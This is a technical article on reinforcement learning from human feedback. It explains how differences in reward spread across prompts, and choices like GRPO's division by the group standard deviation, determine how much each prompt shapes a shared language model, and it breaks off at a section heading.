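# How differences in reward spread divide a language model's learning among its prompts

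## Background: one model, many prompts and a reward learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same request. A second network learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. They usually do this after the model has learned from a large body of text and from example answers that people wrote.

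A *prompt*, $x$, is the text a user sends, and a *response*, $y$, is the text the model returns. The *policy*, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The *reward model*, $r(x,y)$, is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the data used to train the reward model. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date, while the other suggests saying that the student was busy and the professor has to deal with it. A person marks the polite response as better, and the reward model learns from many thousands of such comparisons.

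*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, on some 33,000 prompts. Of these prompts, which were used to train the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. The rest included chat, rewriting, summaries and several smaller categories. Reinforcement learning then trained one network across all these kinds of prompt, using 31,000 prompts without human labels and scoring the responses with the reward model instead of the contractors.

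### The objective

Leaving refinements aside, the training tries to make this quantity large:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is the average reward over the policy's responses to one prompt. The outer average is taken over the prompts in the training set $D$. Developers can see and choose one kind of weight in the outer average, which is how often each kind of prompt occurs in $D$. For example, OpenAI allowed at most 200 prompts per user when it built InstructGPT, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the training set.

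A second kind of weight arises without anyone having to choose it. The outer average counts one unit of reward on a cooking question the same as one unit on a medical question, though the formula doesn't guarantee that the two units are worth the same.

In practice, developers also subtract a penalty equal to $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model from which training started. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that model, and the penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards badly written text that still gets a high reward.

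### What comparisons fix and what they leave open

To get from marks on pairs to a number for each response, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The difference on the right is the *reward gap* between the two responses, and in this model it equals the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the higher-reward response, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that a judge perceives each response's reward plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, then picks the response with the higher total. Developers fit the reward model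 by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ won the comparison and $y_l$ lost it.

This formula depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$, perhaps 5 for the professor's email and −2 for a cake recipe, therefore leaves every predicted preference and the fit to the data unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a function of the prompt. It proves that equivalent rewards give the same preferences and the same best policy under the KL penalty. So a response that scores 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better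 than a response that scores 2 on another. InstructGPT's makers used this freedom to shift their whole reward model by one constant, so that the contractors' own example answers scored 0 on average.

The constant is equally harmless in the policy's training. The developers improve the policy by following the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which the expected reward rises fastest. The classic formula for it, REINFORCE, is

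$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the *score function*, is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable, so each response pushes in its own direction in proportion to its reward. Adding $c(x)$ to the rewards of a prompt adds this to the prompt's part of the gradient:

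$$c(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of 1 is zero.

Tripling all the rewards of one prompt, by contrast, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 3. This raises the predicted preference from 73% to 95%, so a reward model that fitted the data before no longer does. It also triples the prompt's part of the policy gradient. With the KL penalty, it changes the best policy too, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Tripling the reward on one prompt therefore has the same effect on the best policy as cutting $\beta$ to a third on that prompt alone.

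A learned reward model can easily put its scores far apart on one prompt and close together on another. A developer wouldn't triple the rewards of one prompt without a reason, but an accidental difference in scale affects the policy gradient in the same way as a deliberate one.

### Reward spread and group sampling

The quantity to watch is the *reward spread* of a prompt, the standard deviation of the reward over the responses that the current policy gives to it:

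$$s(x)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]}$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the prompt, and $s(x)^2$ is the within-prompt reward variance. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does not change the spread, and multiplying them by 3 triples it.

Reward spread depends on both the policy and the reward model, whereas the reward gap between two given responses depends only on the reward model. A competent policy answers "Paris" nearly every time it is asked for the capital of France, so the spread on that prompt is close to zero. The reward gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" may be enormous, but it adds little to the spread because the policy almost never answers "Lyon".

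Estimating a prompt's reward spread requires more than one response. According to Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, early RLHF commonly used a single response per prompt in each batch, and drawing many became common with the training of models for mathematical reasoning. In *group sampling*, the policy produces $G$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the scores are used to estimate both the average reward and the spread. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which describes the training of one such reasoning model, gives the usual estimate of the spread as the square root of the average squared distance from the group's mean.

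The group also solves a practical problem. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards is harmless only on average. If all rewards for a prompt lie near 10 and the developers draw one response, that response gets a strong push upwards whether it was good or bad, and it takes many draws for the pushes to cancel. Nearly every method therefore replaces the reward with an *advantage*, the response's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. Some methods then divide the advantage by a scale, and this is where methods begin to differ in how they treat spread.

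### Two ways of forming the advantage

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts an average and stops there. The idea comes from Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, who were training a network to find short tours for the travelling salesman problem and drew several tours for each map. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought it to RLHF as a simpler alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, which normally needs an additional network to predict rewards. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the *other* responses in its group:

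$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the baseline is then independent of the response being evaluated. In the second form, which follows from a line of algebra, RLOO subtracts the group mean and multiplies the result by a factor slightly above 1. This factor is the same for every prompt with the same group size, so it does not favour any of them.

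Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) goes one step further. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for a model that solved mathematics problems, with 64 responses to each question and a learned reward model to score them. The advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

so the group's own standard deviation, the estimate of $s(x)$, ends up in the denominator. The name for this step from here on is *own-spread division*. GRPO differs from RLOO in other respects too (it limits the size of each update as PPO does, and it handles response length and the KL penalty in its own way), but none of these has to do with the definition of the advantage.

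Two invented prompts with four responses each show the difference.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 10.3, 10.1, 9.9, 9.7 |
| Group mean | 0 | 10 |
| Reward spread | 2.24 | 0.224 |
| RLOO advantages | 4, 1.33, −1.33, −4 | 0.4, 0.13, −0.13, −0.4 |
| GRPO advantages | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Both methods rightly ignore that B's rewards are higher overall, because that reflects only the arbitrary constant. RLOO keeps the tenfold difference in spread, while GRPO removes it with one extra division. Interconnects fairly describes the two computations as almost identical in modern code, since they differ only in that division. With a single prompt, the division only makes all the steps longer or shorter, but with thousands of prompts in the same training run, it determines how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

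The original argument for GRPO does not settle whether to divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* defends the group-relative advantage on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons between outputs for the same question. This is a good argument for subtracting the mean, because comparisons don't determine what constant is added to all of a question's rewards. It doesn't justify the division, because under the Bradley–Terry model comparisons do determine the size of the difference between two rewards. *Klear-Reasoner* credits the normalization with removing "advantage bias across prompts", but calling it "bias" assumes that A's larger advantages are a distortion. They might be, but they might also be the most useful information the reward model provides about A.

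### Three reasons to give a prompt more weight

Whether A deserves ten times the weight of B depends on what would justify extra weight. There are at least three possible justifications, and they imply different weights even for ordinary prompts.

The *stakes* of a prompt are how much it matters to people whether the answer is good or bad. Suppose someone writes, "My father took his blood pressure tablet twice this morning. What should I do?" A careless answer could put him in hospital. The comparison data have no obvious place to record stakes, because a contractor's preference for safe advice over dangerous advice produces one comparison, and so does a preference for a polite email over a rude one.

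*Room for improvement* is how much further training could still raise the quality of the answers. For example, a prompt might ask for five cheap vegetarian dinners that need no oven and never repeat a main ingredient. If the policy meets all the conditions in some attempts and breaks one in others, it has room to improve, although the result matters very little. Developers of reasoning models already select prompts by roughly this criterion. Interconnects reports that the Kimi k1.5 team had a model answer every question ten times and used the share of correct answers to measure difficulty, and that the Open-Reasoner-Zero team discarded problems that a model never solved or solved too often.

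*Reliability* is how far reward differences on a prompt reflect real differences in quality rather than noise. When a user wants a cake recipe converted from cups to grams, anyone can check the answer against a conversion table. But one of the illustrative prompts for InstructGPT asks for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, and two sensible readers may well disagree about which story is better. The contractors who produced the training data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another 72.6% of the time across all kinds of prompts, so disagreement was common, but the average doesn't show which prompts caused it. Automatic checks can also be unreliable. The Kimi team excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions because a model can guess the right option through bad reasoning and still be rewarded.

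Reward spread can be a poor guide to these considerations. The tablet question has high stakes, but a decent policy may already give sound advice 999 times in 1,000. Most groups of 64 responses would then contain no bad answer, and the measured spread could be tiny. The bear story might have a wide spread despite low stakes and a reward model that has mostly learned the taste of a few contractors. Someone setting the weights by hand would presumably multiply the three considerations together, since a prompt with nothing left to learn, or with rewards that are pure noise, merits little weight however much is at stake.

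When developers leave rewards unscaled, prompts with a wide reward spread tend to have more influence on the shared network, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Does this extra influence reflect a prompt's stakes, room for improvement or reliability, or only how the reward model was made? If it reflects a mixture of these, is it better to keep the spread, divide it out or use some other weight?

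## How a prompt's reward spread limits and scales its gradient

A wide reward spread gives a prompt more influence only if it makes the prompt's contribution to the policy gradient larger. Multiplying a single prompt's rewards by a constant greater than 1 widens their spread and always makes its contribution larger. When comparing different prompts, the one with the wider spread tends to have the larger contribution, but exceptions are easy to construct.

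### The gradient as a covariance

Take one prompt $x$. Write $\psi(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the score function and $g(x)$ for the gradient of the prompt's average reward. REINFORCE gives $g(x)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\,\psi(y)]$, where the average runs over the policy's responses. Since the score function averages to zero, subtracting the average reward changes nothing:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\psi(y)\big]=\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(x,y),\,\psi(y)\big)$$

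The gradient for one prompt is the covariance of the reward and the score function. It is large when a single change to the parameters would make most good responses more probable and most bad ones less probable. It is small when the rewards hardly vary, or when no small change to the parameters would shift much probability from bad responses to good ones.

By the formula, multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by $c$ multiplies its gradient by $c$, because every difference $r-\bar r$ scales by $c$ and $\psi$ depends only on the policy.

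Two different prompts usually differ in more than scale, and for them spread sets only an upper limit. Let $e$ be the unit vector that points along $g(x)$. The length of the gradient is then the covariance of the reward with the single number $e\cdot\psi(y)$, and any covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations:

$$\|g(x)\|=\rho(x)\,s(x)\,f(x)\;\le\;s(x)\,f(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the reward spread, $f(x)$ is the standard deviation of $e\cdot\psi(y)$, and $\rho(x)$ is the correlation, which lies between 0 and 1. The factor $f(x)$ measures how strongly a small step along the gradient changes the response probabilities. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Because $e$ depends on the rewards, $f(x)$ does too, so people who want a factor that depends only on the policy replace it with $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\psi(y)\|^2}$, which is at least as large.

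This is only an upper bound, because $\rho$ can be well below 1. Suppose a model is answering the student who has to write to a professor, and its only adjustable parameter controls the length of replies. At every length, half the replies are polite and earn a reward of 1, and half are rude and earn −1. The spread is 1, but the gradient is zero because long and short replies earn the same reward on average. In a network with billions of parameters, some direction will usually separate polite replies from rude ones, so an exact zero is unlikely. Still, $\rho$ and $f$ can differ from prompt to prompt.

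A tiny spread therefore guarantees a tiny gradient, but a prompt with a large spread can still have a small one. Some recent papers overlook this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) derives the same upper bound and uses it to justify a training loss that increases the variance of a learned cost function, arguing that a higher bound ensures a more informative gradient. That is true if the extra variance comes from multiplying all the costs by a constant, but not in general. *MMR1* (2025), which describes the training of a model that reasons about images and text, goes further and presents a theorem that expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. Such a lower bound needs extra conditions, because in the example of the professor's email the variance is 1 and no improvement is possible.

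### Three prompts with two responses each

The smallest useful case has two responses, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and a reward gap $D$ in favour of the first. Let the only parameter be the logit $z$, where $p=\sigma(z)$. The average reward is the worse response's reward plus $pD$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$g=p(1-p)\,D,\qquad s=D\sqrt{p(1-p)},\qquad g=s\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

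With two responses and one parameter the correlation is always 1, so the gradient reaches its ceiling exactly, and $f$ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

The letters A, B and C now stand for three invented prompts. A is the request for five vegetarian dinners, where the policy meets all the conditions half the time and the reward model scores success far above failure. B is the story about the bear and the seal, which has two versions that the reward model scores almost the same. C is the question about the blood pressure tablet, where the policy gives the sound answer 99 times in 100.

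| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap $D$ | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Probability $p$ of the better response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Reward spread $s$ | 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Score-function factor $f$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Gradient $g$ | 1 | 0.125 | 0.04 |

A and B differ only in the gap, so A has eight times the spread and eight times the gradient. C's spread is about 60% wider than B's, but its gradient is less than a third as long. The policy's near-certainty on C shrinks the gradient through both the spread and the score function.

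The same formulas give $g=s^2/D$. Halving the spread by halving the gap halves the gradient, but halving it by making the policy more certain, with the gap unchanged, cuts the gradient to a quarter. The spread alone doesn't show which change occurred. The gradient's dependence on certainty also counts against a further step in *MMR1*, which treats the score-function factor as lying between two model-dependent constants and concludes that reward variance is the only property of a prompt that controls how widely its sampled gradients scatter. In the two-response case, the factor goes to zero as the policy becomes certain, so a positive lower constant can exist only while the policy stays away from certainty.

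The quadratic relation is the one that applies to verifiable rewards, where the gap is always 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact update for a group of $G$ responses of which $k$ are correct. Without own-spread division it is

$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,\big(\bar\psi_{\text{right}}-\bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages of the score function over the right and the wrong responses. The fraction is the group's reward variance. With eight responses it is 0.25 when four are right and 0.11 when one is right. Own-spread division replaces the variance with its square root, which gives 0.5 and 0.33. Bay and Yearick call the standard deviation "exactly the size of the training update". In their one-parameter model it is, because there the contrast between right and wrong always has length 1. In a real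 network the length of that contrast varies from prompt to prompt, so the identity gives the multiplier exactly and leaves the rest open.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a more careful version for GRPO with rewards of +1 and −1, in which the gradient, apart from the KL penalty, is at most a constant times the group's reward spread. Spread still limits the gradient after GRPO divides by it because the division removes only one of the two factors of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the gradients of A, B and C by their spreads gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.10. This removes the effect of the eightfold difference in reward gap between A and B, but C still has a smaller gradient because the policy is nearly certain on that prompt.

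### Solved prompts and stuck prompts

Suppose that on prompt C the policy gave the sound advice 1 time in 100 instead of 99. The formulas are symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so the spread is again 0.40 and the gradient 0.04. But training could now raise the average reward by 3.96, which is 99 times the 0.04 it could add before.

A low spread can thus mean that the prompt is *solved*, with nearly all responses good, or that the policy is *stuck*, with nearly all responses bad. A small gradient is desirable on a solved prompt, since there is little left to gain, but the gradient is also small on a stuck prompt, where the policy has the most to learn.

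As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, when rewards are right-or-wrong, the variance within a group is zero exactly when all the responses are correct or all are wrong, and standard implementations of GRPO then set every advantage to zero. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, this happens in a fraction $p^G+(1-p)^G$ of groups of $G$ responses. A problem that the policy solves 5% of the time gives no signal in about two thirds of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

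A developer with an automatic checker can tell a solved prompt from a stuck one by the average reward, which is 1 on a solved prompt and 0 on a stuck one. The average from a learned reward model can't distinguish them, because human comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Eight responses that all score about 7 may all be excellent or all be poor. InstructGPT's adjustment does not help, since it shifted all prompts by the same amount. A good reference answer to the same prompt would help. The gap between its reward and the group's average is meaningful to the extent that the reward model is accurate, and a large gap with a low spread would suggest that the policy is stuck.

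### The 2023 experiments on vanishing gradients

The link between spread and gradient became a subject of its own when Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a ceiling for language models and tested its consequences. Their theorem, for rewards between −1 and 1, is

$$\|g(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,s(x)^{2/3}$$

$L$ is the length of the response in tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. The factor $\gamma(x)$ measures how sensitive the network's raw scores for the next token are to its parameters. It is the largest first-order change in those scores that a parameter change of unit size can cause at any position, after any possible beginning of a response.

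The exponent of 2/3 comes from the proof, which separates out the responses whose reward lies more than a threshold $t$ from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, these responses have a total probability of at most $s^2/t^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma s^2/t^2$ to the gradient. The remaining responses have nearly equal rewards and contribute at most $2L\gamma t$. Setting $t=s^{2/3}$ gives the theorem. The proof also limits the length of the score function to $2L\gamma$, so applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the covariance formula gives a bound of $2L\gamma s$. This is lower than the theorem's bound for every spread that such rewards allow, and 30 times lower at a spread of 0.001.

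Razin and colleagues also showed that the limit applies to PPO, whose gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each round of updates.

They then tested GPT-2 and T5-base, two language models that are tiny by today's standards, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. For each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset, they sampled ten responses from the original model to estimate the average and spread of its rewards. They trained one copy of the model with PPO and another by supervised learning on reference answers. Supervised learning served as a comparison because its gradient does not involve the reward. If the model's responses to high-spread prompts were simply easier to change, they would change more under both methods.

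| Dataset | Reward | Correlation, reinforcement learning | Correlation, supervised | Average reward: before, after reinforcement learning, after supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | overlap with reference | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.110, 0.102, 0.493 |
| ToTTo | overlap with reference | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.024, 0.098, 0.305 |
| CommonGen | overlap with reference | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.130, 0.163, 0.224 |
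| IWSLT 2017 | overlap with reference | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.175, 0.239, 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | overlap with reference | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.227, 0.260, 0.279 |
| DailyDialog | overlap with reference | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.191, 0.224, 0.189 |
| IMDB | sentiment classifier | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.831, 0.890, 0.880 |

The correlations are between a prompt's initial spread and how much its average reward changes. On NarrativeQA (questions about a text) and ToTTo (one-sentence descriptions of a table), the correlation is substantial under reinforcement learning and small under supervised training, as the theory predicts. These datasets contained many stuck prompts. The original model often continued the given text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its responses earned the same low reward. On IMDB (film reviews), most of the low-spread prompts already had a high reward, so neither method changed them much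 and the two correlations are equal. The other four datasets lie in between, with a modest difference for IWSLT 2017 (translation).

In these correlations, a fall in reward counts the same as a rise. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning didn't improve the average training reward at all, so the correlation of 0.48 there shows only that rewards changed more on high-spread prompts.

The stuck prompts might also be explained by poor sampling instead of small gradients, since with so many possible texts, the policy might never have produced a good answer during training. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with at most ten possible outputs, so they could compute the exact gradient from the reward of every label. They used images of digits, small photographs, and pairs of sentences with similarity ratings. First they trained each model to divide its probability about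 evenly among several randomly chosen labels per example. Then they gave one label a reward of 1 and all others −1. For 90% of the examples, the rewarded label was one the model already used, so the spread was large. For the other 10%, it was a label the model rarely used, so nearly all of the model's probability was on labels with a reward of −1 and the spread was small.

Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on the low-spread examples in 5,000 passes through the data, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum on both kinds. The failure persisted when wrong labels earned 0.5, which gave the low-spread examples a fairly high average reward at the start. This is good evidence that low spread itself slows learning, though the experimenters made the stuck examples artificially. In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning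 needs to get a misclassified example right grows at least like $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the spread, whereas the time for supervised training grows at most like $\ln(1/s)$. Once the spread is small, reducing it tenfold makes the lower bound on reinforcement learning's time about a hundred times larger, but adds only a fixed amount to the upper bound for supervised training.

Adam, the optimizer nearly everyone uses to train these networks, only partly corrects for this. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradient, so a uniformly small gradient doesn't lead to uniformly small steps. But Adam works on the gradient of a whole batch, after the prompts' contributions have been added up. If A contributes 1 to a parameter's gradient and B contributes 0.125, Adam rescales the sum and B still supplies a ninth of it. Adam can make up for B's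 low spread only on parameters that the other prompts hardly affect. The GRUE experiments all used Adam and still showed the problem. A higher learning rate doesn't fix it either, because it scales every prompt's contribution equally. On NarrativeQA, the three higher rates that Razin and colleagues tried all reduced the final training reward, from 0.101 to between 0.012 and 0.053.

Supervised training beforehand did work, raising the reward after reinforcement learning to 0.537. Supervised training on just 1% of the labelled examples, for 40% of the usual steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. The usual RLHF recipe already includes this stage, as InstructGPT's did, so prompts on which the policy doesn't attempt the task are probably much rarer in practice than they were in these tests.

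### Measurements since then

None of the 2023 experiments used a reward learned from human feedback, a limit that Razin and colleagues acknowledge. The sentiment classifier for IMDB comes closest, and the remaining GRUE rewards are formulas for overlap with a reference text. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) uses learned reward models, but it relates variance to training speed across reward models, not across prompts.

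Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *RAGEN-2*. They trained language models to act over several steps in environments such as box-pushing puzzles, mathematics problems and a simulated web shop. They sorted prompts into six equally large groups by reward variance and measured the length of the gradient for each group. The reward part of the gradient rose steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was the same in all six. A low-spread prompt therefore still contributes to the update, but mostly through terms that don't depend on whether the answer was good.

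Wang and colleagues describe the groups with the lowest reward spread inconsistently. In the text, they write that the reward part of the gradient nearly vanishes, but in their graph's caption they write that substantial gradients persist with almost no useful signal. Dividing by each prompt's own spread could produce the gradients described in the caption, because dividing by a very small spread magnifies tiny chance differences between responses. The rewards came from the environments and not from human comparisons, so the result does not show how closely gradient length would follow spread under a learned reward model.

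*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting each prompt's rewards to increase their variance under the initial policy, and infers from a theorem that this will speed up training. The method then trains with GRPO, which divides by the spread of each prompt's rewards and so cancels any common rescaling of them. Any gain must therefore come from changing the relative sizes of the reward gaps between responses, which changes what the policy learns to prefer and by how much.

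Spread can also come from luck. In one of the environments Wang and colleagues used, the model crosses a frozen lake and sometimes slips in a direction it did not choose. Training only on the prompts with the highest variance helped clearly when up to half of the moves were random, but the advantage faded when 80% or more were. Slips widen the spread and raise the upper limit on the gradient's size, but they are independent of the model's choices, so over many attempts they cancel out of the covariance. A reward model's errors don't cancel, because the same response gets the same mistaken score every time. If a reward model overrates happy endings, the bear story gets a wider spread and a larger gradient, and the policy learns to write happy endings.

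## How prompts compete for one set of parameters

An inflated gradient on the bear story affects the answers about blood pressure tablets only because the same parameters produce both.

### If every prompt had its own parameters

If every prompt had its own parameters, the training objective would split into a separate problem for each prompt. Multiplying one prompt's rewards by $c$ would make each of its steps $c$ times as long without changing their direction. With small enough steps, the policy for that prompt would follow the same path $c$ times as fast and reach the same solution.

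With two responses and one logit $z$, the delay is easy to calculate. The logit grows at the rate $p(1-p)D$, so the time it needs to rise from 0 to $z$ is

$$t=\frac{2z+e^{z}-e^{-z}}{D}$$

where one unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1. The request for five vegetarian dinners, with its reward gap of 4, goes from an even split to 99% good answers in 27 units. The bear story, with a gap of 0.5, needs 216. At the moment when the dinners reach 99%, the story stands at 90%, and it gets to 99% later. The Adam optimizer would remove most of even this delay, since it would rescale each prompt's private parameters separately.

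This holds only with exact gradients and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the developers estimate gradients from a few sampled responses, a large step after an unlucky draw can make the policy give the worse response almost every time before it has sampled the better one often enough. With a KL penalty, rescaling the rewards also changes the best policy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves a related result for training on a single problem, where the reward is agreement with the model's other answers and a second term keeps the answers varied. With exact gradients, changing the learning rate or dividing both terms by the same quantity doesn't change the policies at which training can settle, but dividing only the reward term does.

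### The effect of one prompt's update on another

All prompts share a language model's parameters, so a training step that improves the answers to one prompt also changes the answers to others. Often the other answers improve too. For example, a model that learns to check every condition in the request for dinners may also check the conditions in a request for a travel plan. But the change can also make other answers worse, as when a model that learns to give stories happy endings starts to write condolence letters in a cheerful tone.

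Let $g(x)$ again be the gradient of prompt $x$'s average reward, and let $w(x)$ be the weight that the training method gives the prompt. A small step of size $\eta$ along the weighted sum of the gradients changes the average reward of a prompt $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta \bar r(x')\approx \eta\sum_x w(x)\,g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

The inner product $g(x)\cdot g(x')$ measures how much an update for $x$ helps or harms $x'$. It can have either sign when the prompts are different, but when they are the same it is the squared length of the gradient, so it can't be negative. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa et al., 2026) uses this inner product to define positive and negative interference between prompts for right-or-wrong rewards, and the derivation is the same for any other reward.

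The inner product of two prompts' gradients equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Rescaling a prompt's rewards changes only the length of its gradient, so it can't change whether that prompt helps or hurts another. But it can change whether the combined effect of several prompts on another is positive or negative. A prompt that gains from nine others and loses from a tenth will get worse if the tenth's gradient is large enough.

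### Two styles and one shared logit

Suppose a model can answer in a cautious style, with warnings and advice to ask a professional, or in a brief style. A single logit $z$, shared by all prompts, sets the probability $p=\sigma(z)$ of the cautious style. The training set has four prompts. The reward model scores the cautious style 4 points higher on the tablet question, and the brief style 1 point higher on each of the other three prompts (the capital of France, the cake recipe and the email to the professor).

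| Push towards the cautious style | Raw rewards | Own-spread division |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet question | +4 | +1 |
| Capital of France | −1 | −1 |
| Cake recipe | −1 | −1 |
| Email to the professor | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | +1 | −2 |
| Style after training | cautious on all four | brief on all four |

The raw pushes are multiples of $p(1-p)$, and the divided pushes are multiples of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Both factors are positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so neither sum of pushes changes sign during training, and the model ends up with the same style for every prompt.

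Training on raw rewards favours caution by 4 to 3 because it adds up the reward differences, while own-spread division counts each prompt equally and so goes against caution by 3 to 1. Favouring caution is sensible if the gap of 4 reflects the harm that a careless answer about medicine can do. If the reward model simply overrates warnings on medical questions, the model has become long-winded on three everyday questions for no benefit. Counting prompts is also partly arbitrary, because the count depends on which prompts the developers happened to collect. With three more questions about tablets in the training set, own-spread division would favour caution by 4 to 3.

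A real network can usually distinguish the tablet question from the cake recipe. We can model this by giving each prompt its own logit $u_i$ and letting $z+u_i$ determine its style. All four prompts can then end up with the style that the reward model scores higher, and the weights influence the order in which they reach it.

The model starts with an even split between caution and brevity, and all the logits have the same learning rate. Under raw rewards, the tablet question's private logit moves by 4 towards caution and the shared logit by 1, so the model quickly becomes cautious about tablets. On each of the other prompts, the private push of 1 towards brevity cancels the shared push towards caution, so those prompts don't improve until the tablet question's gradient has shrunk. Under own-spread division, the three everyday prompts each move by 3 towards brevity, but the tablet question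 also moves by 1 towards brevity. The model's answers to it get worse at first and recover only when the other prompts have nearly settled. If training stops early, either method can leave some prompts with the wrong style.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly the same system years before anyone applied it to language-model prompts. Its example has two situations, two actions and one shared parameter alongside the private ones. A different action is correct in each situation, and the cosine between the two gradients is −1/2 throughout training. One situation therefore gets worse whenever the other's gradient is more than twice as long. Both rewards are equal in the example, so the gradients differ in length only because of the current chance of success. A wider reward gap would also make a gradient longer. In general, if the gradients of two equally weighted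 prompts have a negative cosine $\rho$, one prompt gets worse whenever the other's gradient is more than $1/|\rho|$ times as long.

Schaul and colleagues found that after one situation has won, the policy is stuck in the other, so learning almost stops before it picks up again. With eight situations, they saw a series of these plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. The plateaus largely disappeared when each situation had its own network. They also disappeared under supervised learning, which doesn't stall on prompts where the policy is stuck, even though the gradients conflicted just as much.

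### How much prompts interfere in language models

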